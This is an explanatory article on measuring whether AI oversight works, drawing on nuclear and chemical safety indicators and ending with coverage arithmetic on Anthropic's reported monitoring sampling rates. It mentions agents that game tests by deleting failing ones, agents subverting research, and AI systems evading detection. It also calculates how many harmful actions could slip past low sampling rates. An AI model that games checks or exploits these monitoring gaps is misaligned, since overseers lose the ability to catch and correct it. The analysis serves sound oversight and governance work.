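# Indicators of whether AI governance and oversight work, and how they are gamed

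## What does it mean for AI oversight to work, and why is that hard to observe?

A governance system for artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, roles, reviews and powers that an organisation or state uses to direct and check how AI is developed and used. Oversight is the part of that system that involves understanding what AI systems and their developers do, and being able to correct or stop it. Boards, regulators and the public all have reasons to ask whether a governance system works. No instrument measures this directly, so people use indicators, which are quantities they can measure and treat as signs of something they cannot.

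In this example, an invented company has AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) write most of its code. A separate program, the monitor, reads the record of the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Four employees review the flags. A committee of senior staff can halt any or all of the agents, and a written policy sets out who does what.

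Suppose a director asks the head of safety whether the company's AI oversight works. The head of safety could hand over the policy, or say that staff reviewed 380 flags last month, that they found nine harmful changes and reversed them, or that no customer has lost any data. Each answer may be true and would probably reassure the director, but each answers a different question.

### From a policy on paper to harm avoided

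| Level | Question | Evidence in the invented company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | Is there a safeguard? | The policy, the monitor, the committee's power to halt agents |
| Activity | Do people use it? | 380 flags reviewed, two committee meetings |
| Performance | Does it catch problems and correct them? | The share of harmful changes that reviewers find and reverse |
| Outcome | Is there less harm because of it? | Outages and data losses, compared with what would have happened otherwise |

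Medicine has used a similar scheme for decades. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian divided indicators of health care quality into structure (staffing, training, facilities), process (what staff do to and for the patient) and outcome (the patient's eventual state). According to *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, a review that uses his scheme, Donabedian expected good structures to promote good processes, and good processes to improve outcomes. His "process" covers both activity and much of performance. For AI oversight it helps to keep the two apart, because a log looks much the same whether a reviewer just clicked through a flag or judged it correctly.

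Donabedian wrote in *The quality of care* (1988) that anyone who assesses quality needs detailed information about the causal links between structure, process and outcome. The summary of his work on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, likewise limits his method to elements of structure or process "with proven connections to key outcomes". This requirement is hard to meet for AI oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are not yet understood.

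Unless the causal links between levels are known to hold, evidence at one level of the table supports weaker conclusions about each level further down. Each link can fail in its own way, and the uncertainty compounds. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that there is an 80% chance that an existing safeguard is really used, an 80% chance that a safeguard in real use catches most problems, and an 80% chance that catching them noticeably reduces harm. Someone who has seen only the policy can then be about 51% confident (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that the whole chain holds.

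Rules can exist without anyone carrying them out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, so the figure doesn't show that the rest were not carried out. But an outsider who only counted requirements would have learned little about what agencies did. The same problem occurs inside companies. If the invented company's policy forbids agents to change live code without human approval, managers may still grant exceptions freely or approve changes after only a glance. A committee that meets every week may also lack a working off switch. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), a conceptual paper with no measurements, argues that governance structures can grow without a matching increase in control, partly because many AI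 systems run on infrastructure that an outside vendor controls.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override the system's output and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor could check this. A checklist would confirm that there is a stop button, that the overseer has had training and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An experiment would measure performance by having overseers watch the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice its errors, intervene when they should and override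 the right decisions.

Only the experiment measures performance, but it is expensive and needs people who know how to run such studies. Its results may not carry over from hiring to medicine, for example, and it may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch nothing. Langer and colleagues propose combining the two, using experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written after the fact. Ineffective oversight may be worse than none. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

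The last link, from performance to outcome, depends partly on luck. Reviewers at the invented company might catch nine out of ten harmful changes and lose a customer database to the tenth, while a rival that catches none gets through the year unharmed. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is surely the right standard, but measuring the reduction requires a comparison with what would have happened without oversight, which nobody can observe, however much data they collect.

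### Leading and lagging indicators

Industries that handle explosive or toxic materials faced these difficulties long before AI companies did, and the terms "leading indicator" and "lagging indicator" come from them. Leading indicators measure the state of safeguards before harm occurs, while lagging indicators count harm or failure afterward. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), written for chemical plants by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes leading indicators from routine checks that key activities happen as intended and uses lagging indicators to show that a desired safety outcome has failed.

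HSE argues for leading indicators because safeguards deteriorate over time, and a major accident usually requires several to fail at once. Whether a failure leads to a minor mishap or a catastrophe is often pure chance, so outcomes can stay good even after safeguards have deteriorated. HSE observed that the failures found after a major incident often surprise senior managers, who had sincerely believed the controls were working. Audits do not always catch these failures, since they may be too infrequent or may check only that the right systems are in place.

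HSE's remedy was to give every critical safeguard one indicator of each kind. For the invented company's monitor, the leading indicator could be the share of planted test cases that it flags in a weekly check, and the lagging indicator the number of harmful changes that engineers discover after the monitor let them through. (Many organisations add a threshold for action to such measures and speak of key risk indicators and key control indicators.)

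Leading and lagging indicators are not always clearly distinct. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, identified three types of measure in the HSE guide. For safety-critical alarms, these are the proportion of alarm tests done on schedule, the proportion of alarms that fail when tested, and the number that fail in use. The guide's examples mostly treat test failures as leading, but one of its lagging indicators also counts them. Hopkins also pointed out that a plant can keep perfectly to its testing schedule and find that many of the alarms don't work. In the terms of the table above, punctual testing is activity and the failure rate is performance. Both can be labelled "leading", so the label alone is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

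Hopkins thought it mattered more whether the events happen often enough to give a rate. BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion prompted a major inquiry, had several hundred escapes of material from its equipment in a single year. Managers could have tracked whether that number rose or fell, even though it is a lagging indicator. Catastrophic explosions at any one site are too rare for their number to show whether safety is improving. The events counted must also be relevant to the hazard being managed. The Longford gas plant in Australia had an excellent record on injuries that kept people off work, but it managed its explosion risks poorly. Similarly, an AI company could not judge the risk of sabotage by its coding agents by counting customer complaints about rude answers.

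### Demand, capacity and achievement

A safeguard can hold steady, and pass every check, while the work it has to cover grows past it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, built a set of definitions around this possibility. Their subject is the use of AI systems to carry out AI research and development itself. An actor has oversight of that process, in their definition, to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is

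gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

The formula does not include capacity, which affects the gap only if someone uses it. Chan and colleagues note that an organisation may leave it unused because of cost or negligence.

In the invented company, we can use hours of careful review as a proxy for all three quantities. In January the agents' output needs 100 hours of review a week. The staff could do 120 but do 90, which leaves a gap of 10 between the hours needed and the hours done. By June the agents produce three times as much code, so 300 hours are needed. The company has hired reviewers and bought better tools, which has raised capacity to 320. But a product launch is close, managers have lent half the reviewers to other teams, and only 150 hours of review take place. The company could truthfully report to its board that capacity has more than doubled and review hours are up by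 two thirds, even though the gap has grown from 10 hours to 150.

Real cases will not be this neat. Chan and colleagues offer no common unit, and they track changes in demand rather than its absolute level because people disagree about how much oversight is worth its cost. The subtraction is probably best used as a guide to what one needs to find out.

Automation can raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Agents raise demand when they produce more work per day or make more errors than people do, and lower it when they make fewer errors. Capacity grows when AI tools help with review or free up researchers' time. It shrinks when a company cuts staff, or when the remaining staff lose the hands-on knowledge of the code they need to spot mistakes.

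Different measurements also bear on different terms. Chan and colleagues propose controlled experiments in which an AI system is instructed to subvert the research process, to measure how often the company's safeguards would detect it. A good result is evidence of capacity, but it doesn't show that anyone takes the same care in routine work. Time records show how many hours people spend on oversight, which is part of what they achieve. The proportion of AI-written work that turns out to have defects comes closest to measuring the gap itself, though it includes only the defects that somebody finds. Many of the measures Chan and colleagues propose are lagging, as they acknowledge, so there may be little time left to act once a trend looks worrying.

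### What zero incidents can mean

Suppose the company has a payments team and a search team. Each accepted 10,000 changes from AI agents last quarter, and each reports no incidents. The payments team examined every change, while the search team examined 100 picked at random. The board's summary page shows identical entries for the two teams.

Suppose that 20 of the changes on each team were harmful, and that reviewers recognise a harmful change whenever they look at one. The payments team would have found all 20, so its zero rules this out. On the search team, each harmful change had a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the team would miss all 20 and report zero is about 82% (0.99 to the power of 20). It would also report zero if none of its changes were harmful.

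Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases called the rule of three. If nobody finds an event in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. The search team checked 100 cases, so the upper limit is 3%, and finding nothing is compatible with about 300 harmful changes among the 10,000. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, draw the same contrast with burglaries: if 99% of a population report that they had none, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% report, one can be much less confident.

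The rule holds only under assumptions that often fail in oversight, including that reviewers recognise a harmful change when they see one. If the payments team's reviewers notice only one harmful change in ten, the code could contain 28 and they would still have about a 5% chance of reporting none. If they approve everything out of habit, even examining all 10,000 changes gives no evidence of how many are harmful.

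Another assumption is that the unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Basiri and Brunsdon describe a burglary database compiled from insurance claims. Households without insurance, which generally have low incomes, appear to have no burglaries because the database excludes them. The equivalent for an AI company is work that never enters the review system. The gaps in an AI company's records could also be deliberate, unlike those in the burglary data. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems could try to evade detection, so the number of recorded subversion incidents might be far below the true number. The most serious cases could then be the most likely to be missing.

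Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing such reports, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions apply almost unchanged to AI oversight, and a report of "no incidents" alone doesn't answer either of them.

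A high incident count is just as hard to interpret. If the search team raised its coverage, the share of changes it examines, from 1% to 50%, and the number of harmful changes stayed at 20, it would expect to find about ten of them where it used to find none. The count would rise because oversight had improved, even though the agents had not changed. A board that had promised bonuses for low incident counts would be penalising the team for examining more changes. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

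## How do key indicators and dashboards work in safety and risk reporting?

An incident count is more useful when people agree in advance how to calculate it, what value is too high, and what must happen at that value. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a scheme, the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), for the country's commercial reactors since 2000. It combines inspections with performance indicators, which each plant's operator calculates and submits every quarter. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators, on topics from coolant leaks to emergency drills. NRC staff give each one a colour based on fixed thresholds and post the result online.

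### Reactor shutdowns, from formula to response

One of the indicators concerns unplanned scrams. A scram is a rapid shutdown of the reactor, triggered either by automatic equipment or by an operator. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

value = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours critical in the past four quarters.

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% capacity. Dividing by hours prevents a plant that ran only half the year from looking safer just because it had less time to fail.

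| Colour | Value | Scrams in a year with 8,000 critical hours | Response if this is the plant's worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Up to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | Routine inspections only |
| White | Above 3.0 | 4 to 6 | The operator looks for the cause, and the NRC inspects that analysis |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | 7 to 28 | The NRC inspects more widely, and its regional head meets senior managers |
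| Red | Above 25.0 | 29 or more | The NRC carries out its deepest inspection and may order a shutdown |

The indicator's colour can depend on how many hours a reactor ran as well as how many scrams it had. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a value of 2.6, which is Green, but three scrams exceed the threshold if the reactor was critical for less than 7,000 hours. The Callaway plant in Missouri had three scrams in 2020 but ran for fewer hours than normal, and GlobalSpec reported that the NRC moved it into the second response category.

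The NRC based the threshold between Green and White on past performance, and the other two on estimated risk. For the first, it looked at the highest value each plant had recorded and chose a figure that about 95% of plants had stayed within, so White means unusual but not necessarily dangerous. For the Yellow and Red thresholds, analysts used risk models of individual plants to find how many scrams would raise the expected frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year (Yellow) or 1 in 10,000 (Red). Those two figures are policy choices. The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it took the 1 in 100,000 figure from its guidance on permanent changes to a plant's licence.

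Some thresholds have a weaker statistical basis. For emergency drills, plants report how often staff perform key tasks, such as notifying the authorities, accurately and on time. NRC staff estimated from old inspection reports that the success rate had been about 96%, counting a task as a success if inspectors had recorded no problem with it. They took the square root of that rate as its standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points. They then subtracted this from 96% and rounded up to a threshold of 90%. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use" of the statistic. For the 120 or so tasks a plant would perform over two years, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points if the tasks are independent. The real basis for the threshold is probably the agreement of a group of federal, state and industry experts, who accepted 90% as a high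 but workable standard.

A plant could also reach 90% by drilling the same well-rehearsed team every time. So the NRC added an indicator for the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in drills, with a threshold of 80%. When both indicators are Green, most of the people who would respond to an accident have practised, and drills usually go well.

The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out an Action Matrix, which combines the indicators with inspection findings rated in the same four colours and places each plant in one of five columns. The matrix doesn't average the colours, so one Yellow result puts a plant in the third column even if everything else is Green. One Red, or more than one Yellow, puts it in the fourth. The fifth is for plants that the NRC will not allow to operate. An indicator that recovers still counts against the plant until the NRC has completed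 the inspection that the indicator triggered.

Several White results could also together move a plant to the third column until the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) ended that in January. Operators must still look for a common cause when several White results fall in the same area, but additional White results no longer move the plant to a higher column. HSE's view is that a major accident usually requires several safeguards to fail at once, which suggests that a cluster of mild warnings may deserve a stronger response than the NRC now requires.

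### What the reactor indicators miss

The NRC tested the original indicators on 17 plants whose performance it had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished the best plants from the worst but were less effective for plants in between. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems that no indicator covered. The NRC relies on inspections to find such problems and to check the operators' figures. It expects a few serious events to come with little or no warning.

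Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. The NRC takes the long record of good results as evidence that plants have improved. In March 2026 it voted for a leaner oversight scheme. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives a 38% cut in routine inspection hours, which includes some changes that were still proposals. The improvement may well be real, but future Green results will probably rest on less independent checking.

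The NRC also colour-rates its own work. One measure is how fully it staffs the inspectors' offices at plants, which it rated yellow for 2025 because seven offices had fallen below 90%. This is an indicator of oversight capacity, in Chan and colleagues' terms, and a board that saw only the plants' results would miss the staffing shortfall.

Industry representatives also worried that counting manual scrams against a plant might make an operator hesitate to shut the reactor down when they should. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original because the new one would probably have missed some shutdowns.

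### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. A miscalibrated gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling while it actually rose to 158 feet. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated.

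At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which created "a false sense of confidence".

The injury figures were real. BP had made significant progress on personal safety, which concerns hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy contained, and it depends on things like corrosion, pressure, alarms and maintenance. A refinery can reduce falls while its pipes corrode. Because falls are much more common than explosions, they dominate any combined injury rate, which can keep improving right up to a disaster.

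Better evidence was available. Internal audits and studies had warned of serious problems since 2002, and a safety plan for 2005 listed a fatal accident at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. The refinery had investigated only three of eight earlier releases from the drum that later overflowed. A required study of the tower's pressure relief system was 13 years overdue. Counts of closed work orders would have been misleading, however, because the maintenance software let staff close an order without doing the repair.

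The Board called on the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade body, and the steelworkers' union to develop a standard set of process safety indicators. In 2010, API published Recommended Practice 754, which has four tiers of indicators. Tier 1 counts releases of material with serious consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps someone off work, or the escape of a large quantity within an hour. Tier 2 counts releases with lesser consequences. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a process going outside its safe limits. Tier 4 covers how well the site maintains its safeguards, such as the share of critical equipment inspections done on time.

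Companies publicly report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events as rates per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in two million hours has a rate of 0.3. An injury counts only if a release caused it, so preventing falls doesn't lower the rate. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for internal use, and sites choose many of the measures themselves. This lets a site track its own weak points, but outsiders don't see the earliest warnings and can compare sites only on incidents that have already happened.

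### Indicators that can refute a safety claim

Makers of self-driving cars must judge whether a design is safe before they have a long record of crashes. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard ties safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims in that argument. Each SPI has a threshold, and crossing it means a claim may be false.

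Suppose a safety case claims that a self-driving car almost never passes close to a pedestrian at speed. The safety performance indicator (SPI) could be the number of such passes per million miles, with a limit taken from the case. If the car exceeds the limit, the developer has to fix the car or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance measure, such as average miles between interventions by a human driver, does not trigger this response and could keep improving even if the car handled people in wheelchairs badly.

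The invented company from the previous section could use the same method. Its case for using coding agents might include the claim that the monitor checks every change the agents make to live code. The matching SPI is the number of those changes with no entry in the monitor's log, with a threshold of zero. A single unlogged change would refute the claim, even if the monitor performed well on every change it checked.

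### Pairing a risk with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, combines several of these ideas for developers of the most capable AI models. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from something the AI system can do to harm. From these it derives pairs of thresholds. A key risk indicator (KRI) measures how large the risk is, such as a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works. Once the KRI crosses its threshold, the KCI must reach a matching level. If it cannot, the developer has to hold back development or deployment.

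The invented company can show how the arithmetic might go. Suppose it will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its agents cause a loss of more than $100 million. Tests suggest that the agents will make two severely harmful changes a year, which is the KRI. Staff guess that one in 200 such changes would cause a loss that large if nobody caught it. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is about 2 × 1/200, or 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the monitor and reviewers together must catch at least 90% of the severe changes. That is the KCI threshold. In general,

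required catch rate = 1 − tolerance ÷ (severe changes per year × chance that an uncaught one causes the loss).

A new model then does five times as much work, and the KRI rises to ten severe changes a year, which raises the required catch rate to 98%. If the safeguards catch 93%, which was more than enough for the old model, the yearly risk is 0.35%, or three and a half times the tolerance. The company must improve the safeguards, give the agents fewer permissions, or keep the new model off live code. A fixed target of 90% for the safeguards would have stayed green throughout.

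The result rests mostly on judgement, though it looks precise. The tolerance is a decision about values, and people outside the company who would bear some of the loss might choose a different tolerance. The figure of one in 200 is a guess about events that have hardly ever happened. If the true figure is one in 40, even the old model needed a catch rate of 98%. The number of severe changes comes from tests, and agents may behave differently in real work. The measured catch rate may also be wrong if the planted problems don't resemble real ones.

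Even the nuclear industry had trouble basing thresholds on risk estimates. Using results from 25 plant risk models, the NRC found that large changes in some indicators barely changed the estimated risk of core damage, so it had to set those thresholds in other ways. AI developers have far less experience to build such models from. Still, writing out the calculation lets critics see which number to dispute, and it gives the company a reason to decide, before a launch date is close, what it would do.

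### Fourteen metrics for automated AI research

Chan and colleagues, whose definition of the oversight gap appeared in the previous section, propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They group the metrics into four types by data source. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to researchers, operational metrics from monitoring daily work, and organisational metrics from facts about staff, spending and policy. They also suggest who should start collecting the more neglected metrics.

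| Type | Metric | Suggested collectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on research tasks | Companies |
| Experimental | 2. The same, compared with humans and human-AI teams | Companies |
| Experimental | 3. Whether oversight catches an AI told to subvert research | None named |
| Experimental | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | None named |
| Experimental | 5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance | None named |
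| Survey | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Companies; third parties design surveys |
| Survey | 7. AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Companies; governments; third parties design surveys |
| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | Companies; third parties build software |
| Operational | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Companies |
| Operational | 10. Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Companies; governments |
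| Organisational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies; third parties |
| Organisational | 12. How computing power is divided among activities | Companies; governments; third parties |
| Organisational | 13. Computing's share of research spending | Companies; governments |
| Organisational | 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies |

Governments would collect their four indicators through confidential reports, and perhaps publish only industry totals, because some of the figures would reveal a company's strategy. Third parties such as non-profit research groups could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources.

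Several of the metrics most relevant to oversight are also among the hardest to collect. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of benchmark scores and staff surveys as high, but that of defect tracking, counts of subversion attempts and tests of the oversight system as low to moderate. A company that started with the easiest metrics would learn a lot about how much research its AI systems can do, but less about whether anyone would notice if the systems did that research badly.

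None of the 14 definitions includes a value at which someone must act. Chan and colleagues say some combinations would be worrying, such as AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, but they don't say how large either rise would have to be. This is understandable, since hardly anyone has collected these measures yet. The NRC could draw its line between Green and White only because it had years of data from the whole industry. A few years of tracking could provide similar data for AI, which would show which companies are unusual, but someone would also need a risk model to judge which are dangerous.

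### What laws and standards require

Laws that require developers to measure AI risk mostly let them choose the measures. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, explain which levels of risk they consider acceptable, and report their assessments to the EU's AI Office. However, the Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers since August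 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what share of internal activity developers must monitor.

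ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. The organisation must decide what to measure, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and offers no certification. Under Measure, one of its four functions, organisations should choose metrics for their most significant risks first, document the risks they can't or won't measure, and check regularly whether the metrics are still suitable.

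Two companies could therefore meet all of these requirements with indicators that nobody can compare. One might set its threshold at a capability that its models reached last year, and the other at one its models may never reach. Every US reactor, by contrast, uses the same formula and the same limits for scrams. The NRC acknowledges that the same value can mean quite different risks at different plants, but a common formula for AI developers would at least show outsiders which ones are doing worse than the rest.

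### Writing an indicator down

An indicator with a name such as "timely review of alerts" can be calculated in many different ways. The nuclear industry has this difficulty even with a long rulebook. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, Riti (2026) argues that the NRC should drop a separate indicator for scrams "with complications". One reason is that four of the eight formal questions submitted to the NRC about indicators since 2022 concerned what counts as a complication.

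For the invented company, a usable definition might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Numerator | Serious flags on which a reviewer recorded a decision within 24 hours |
| Denominator | All serious flags that the monitor raised at least 24 hours before the end of the month, including those still open |
| Data source | The monitor's own log, matched to the reviewers' records |
| Owner | The head of safety, who answers for the figure and any late data |
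| Threshold | Amber below 95%, red below 80% |
| Required action | Amber: a written explanation to the committee within two weeks. Red: agents lose access to live code until the figure has stayed above 95% for two weeks |

The denominator needs particular care. Suppose the monitor raised 100 serious flags. Reviewers decided 60 within a day and five later, and 35 are still open. The result is 60% of all flags, which is red. Counting only closed flags raises it to 60 out of 65, or 92%, which is amber. This calculation leaves out the worst delays because those flags are still open.

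The required action is the easiest field to leave vague. "Management will consider appropriate steps" commits nobody to anything, and a manager under pressure to launch will probably wait another month before acting. The owner should not be the only person who can change the threshold or waive the action.

### Combining indicators on a dashboard

A board has limited time, so staff often combine a dozen indicators into one score or colour. Suppose the invented company reports four figures: the monitor examines 98% of changes, it flags 40% of the harmful changes that testers plant, reviewers handle 97% of flags within a day, and all reviewers have completed their training. The average is 84%. If the dashboard shows green at 80% or above, the board sees green even though the monitor misses most of the planted changes.

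The monitor is missing most of the harmful changes it examines. A harmful change must be examined, flagged and reviewed before anyone stops it. The monitor examines 98% of changes and flags 40% of the harmful ones it examines, and reviewers check 97% of flags within a day. If the steps are independent and reviewers judge every flag correctly, the company catches about 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.97, or 38%, of harmful changes within a day of the flag. Perfect training scores raise the average so much that the monitor could miss three out of four planted problems, a detection rate of 25%, before the average dropped below 80%.

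Letting the worst indicator set the overall colour, much as the NRC does, avoids this but produces more false alarms. If a dashboard had 16 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of crossing its mildest threshold through bad luck, at least one would cross it 56% of the time. Directors who saw amber at most meetings would soon stop asking about it. The NRC therefore responds to a White result with only a limited extra inspection and reserves stronger measures for Yellow or Red. A company could do the same and show the board every indicator that is not green, with its owner and the action already under way.

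A dashboard should also show the underlying numbers beside each colour. A result of 95% could come from 19 cases out of 20 or from 1,900 out of 2,000, and the smaller sample is much weaker evidence. An indicator that nobody calculated this quarter should appear as missing, since last quarter's green doesn't reflect anything that has happened since. Descriptions of the same colour can also be inconsistent. The NRC's technical basis describes Yellow as a significant reduction in safety margin, while its public guide to the same scheme describes it as a minimal one.

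## How much of what AI systems do is reviewed?

One line on the invented company's dashboard gave the share of changes that the monitor examines, which was 98%. This is a coverage figure:

coverage = relevant activity examined ÷ all relevant activity.

Somebody has to decide what counts as relevant activity, and work that nobody counted can't lower the result.

### One month, five coverage figures

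Suppose the company's agents work in five systems. The monitor reads everything they do in three code repositories but nothing they do in the live customer database or the tool that releases new software, because engineers connected the agents to those two later and nobody extended the monitor. In one month the agents take a million actions, of which a thousand are high-stakes, meaning an error or sabotage could do serious damage.

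| Denominator | Total | Examined | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 99% |
| Sessions | 20,000 | 19,600 | 98% |
| Employees using agents | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Systems | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| High-stakes actions | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

All five figures are correct. They differ because the agents do a lot of routine editing in the repositories and little work in the database and the release tool, where most of the dangerous actions take place. A manager can therefore accurately report 99% to the board even though the monitor misses four out of five of the actions that could ruin the company.

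Counting sessions can also mislead, because a session might count as covered when the monitor has read only part of it. A monitor that reads a random 5% of messages will read at least one message in about 99% of 100-message sessions (1 − 0.95^100).

One remedy is to weight each type of action by how much harm it could do:

risk-weighted coverage = Σ(n × w × c) ÷ Σ(n × w),

where n is the number of actions of that type, c is the share examined, and w is the expected harm from one action that nobody examines. If a high-stakes action counts for 100 ordinary ones, the company's coverage is 92%. It is 60% if a high-stakes action counts for 1,000 ordinary ones, and 27% if it counts for 10,000.

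Nobody knows the right weight to within a factor of ten, so the total is not very useful on its own. The formula is more useful for deciding what to monitor next. The company missed 800 high-stakes actions and 9,200 ordinary ones, and the 800 matter more in total if each high-stakes action counts for more than about 12 ordinary ones.

### What Anthropic monitors internally

Real figures are scarce. GovAI writes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that, as far as it is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring, in which a program reads the records of agents' work after the work is done.

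Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its system in an appendix to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers the period up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, condensed that description in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A commentary on the cybersecurity content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same rates. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent, a tool call is the model's request to run a command or use another program, and extended thinking is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates and does not come from Anthropic.

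| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Harmful actions needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All | 1 |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 59 |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
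| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Any traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | About 15,000 |

The categories overlap, and the monitor that reads prompts also reads everything the output-only monitor flags. The output-only monitor covers "most" internal users, and Anthropic leaves some non-coding uses out of offline monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic. All of these readings are automated, while staff read about 50 agent records a week.

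The last column is relevant to one of Anthropic's main arguments. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so much before succeeding that somebody would catch it at least once. If a company samples actions at random at a rate r, the chance that it examines at least one of k harmful actions is 1 − (1 − r)^k. At 25%, 11 harmful actions give a 95% chance, so the argument is fairly strong for common coding tools. At 0.2%, an agent could take hundreds of harmful actions and probably none of them would be sampled. Even if a monitor examines a harmful action, it may fail to recognise it as harmful.

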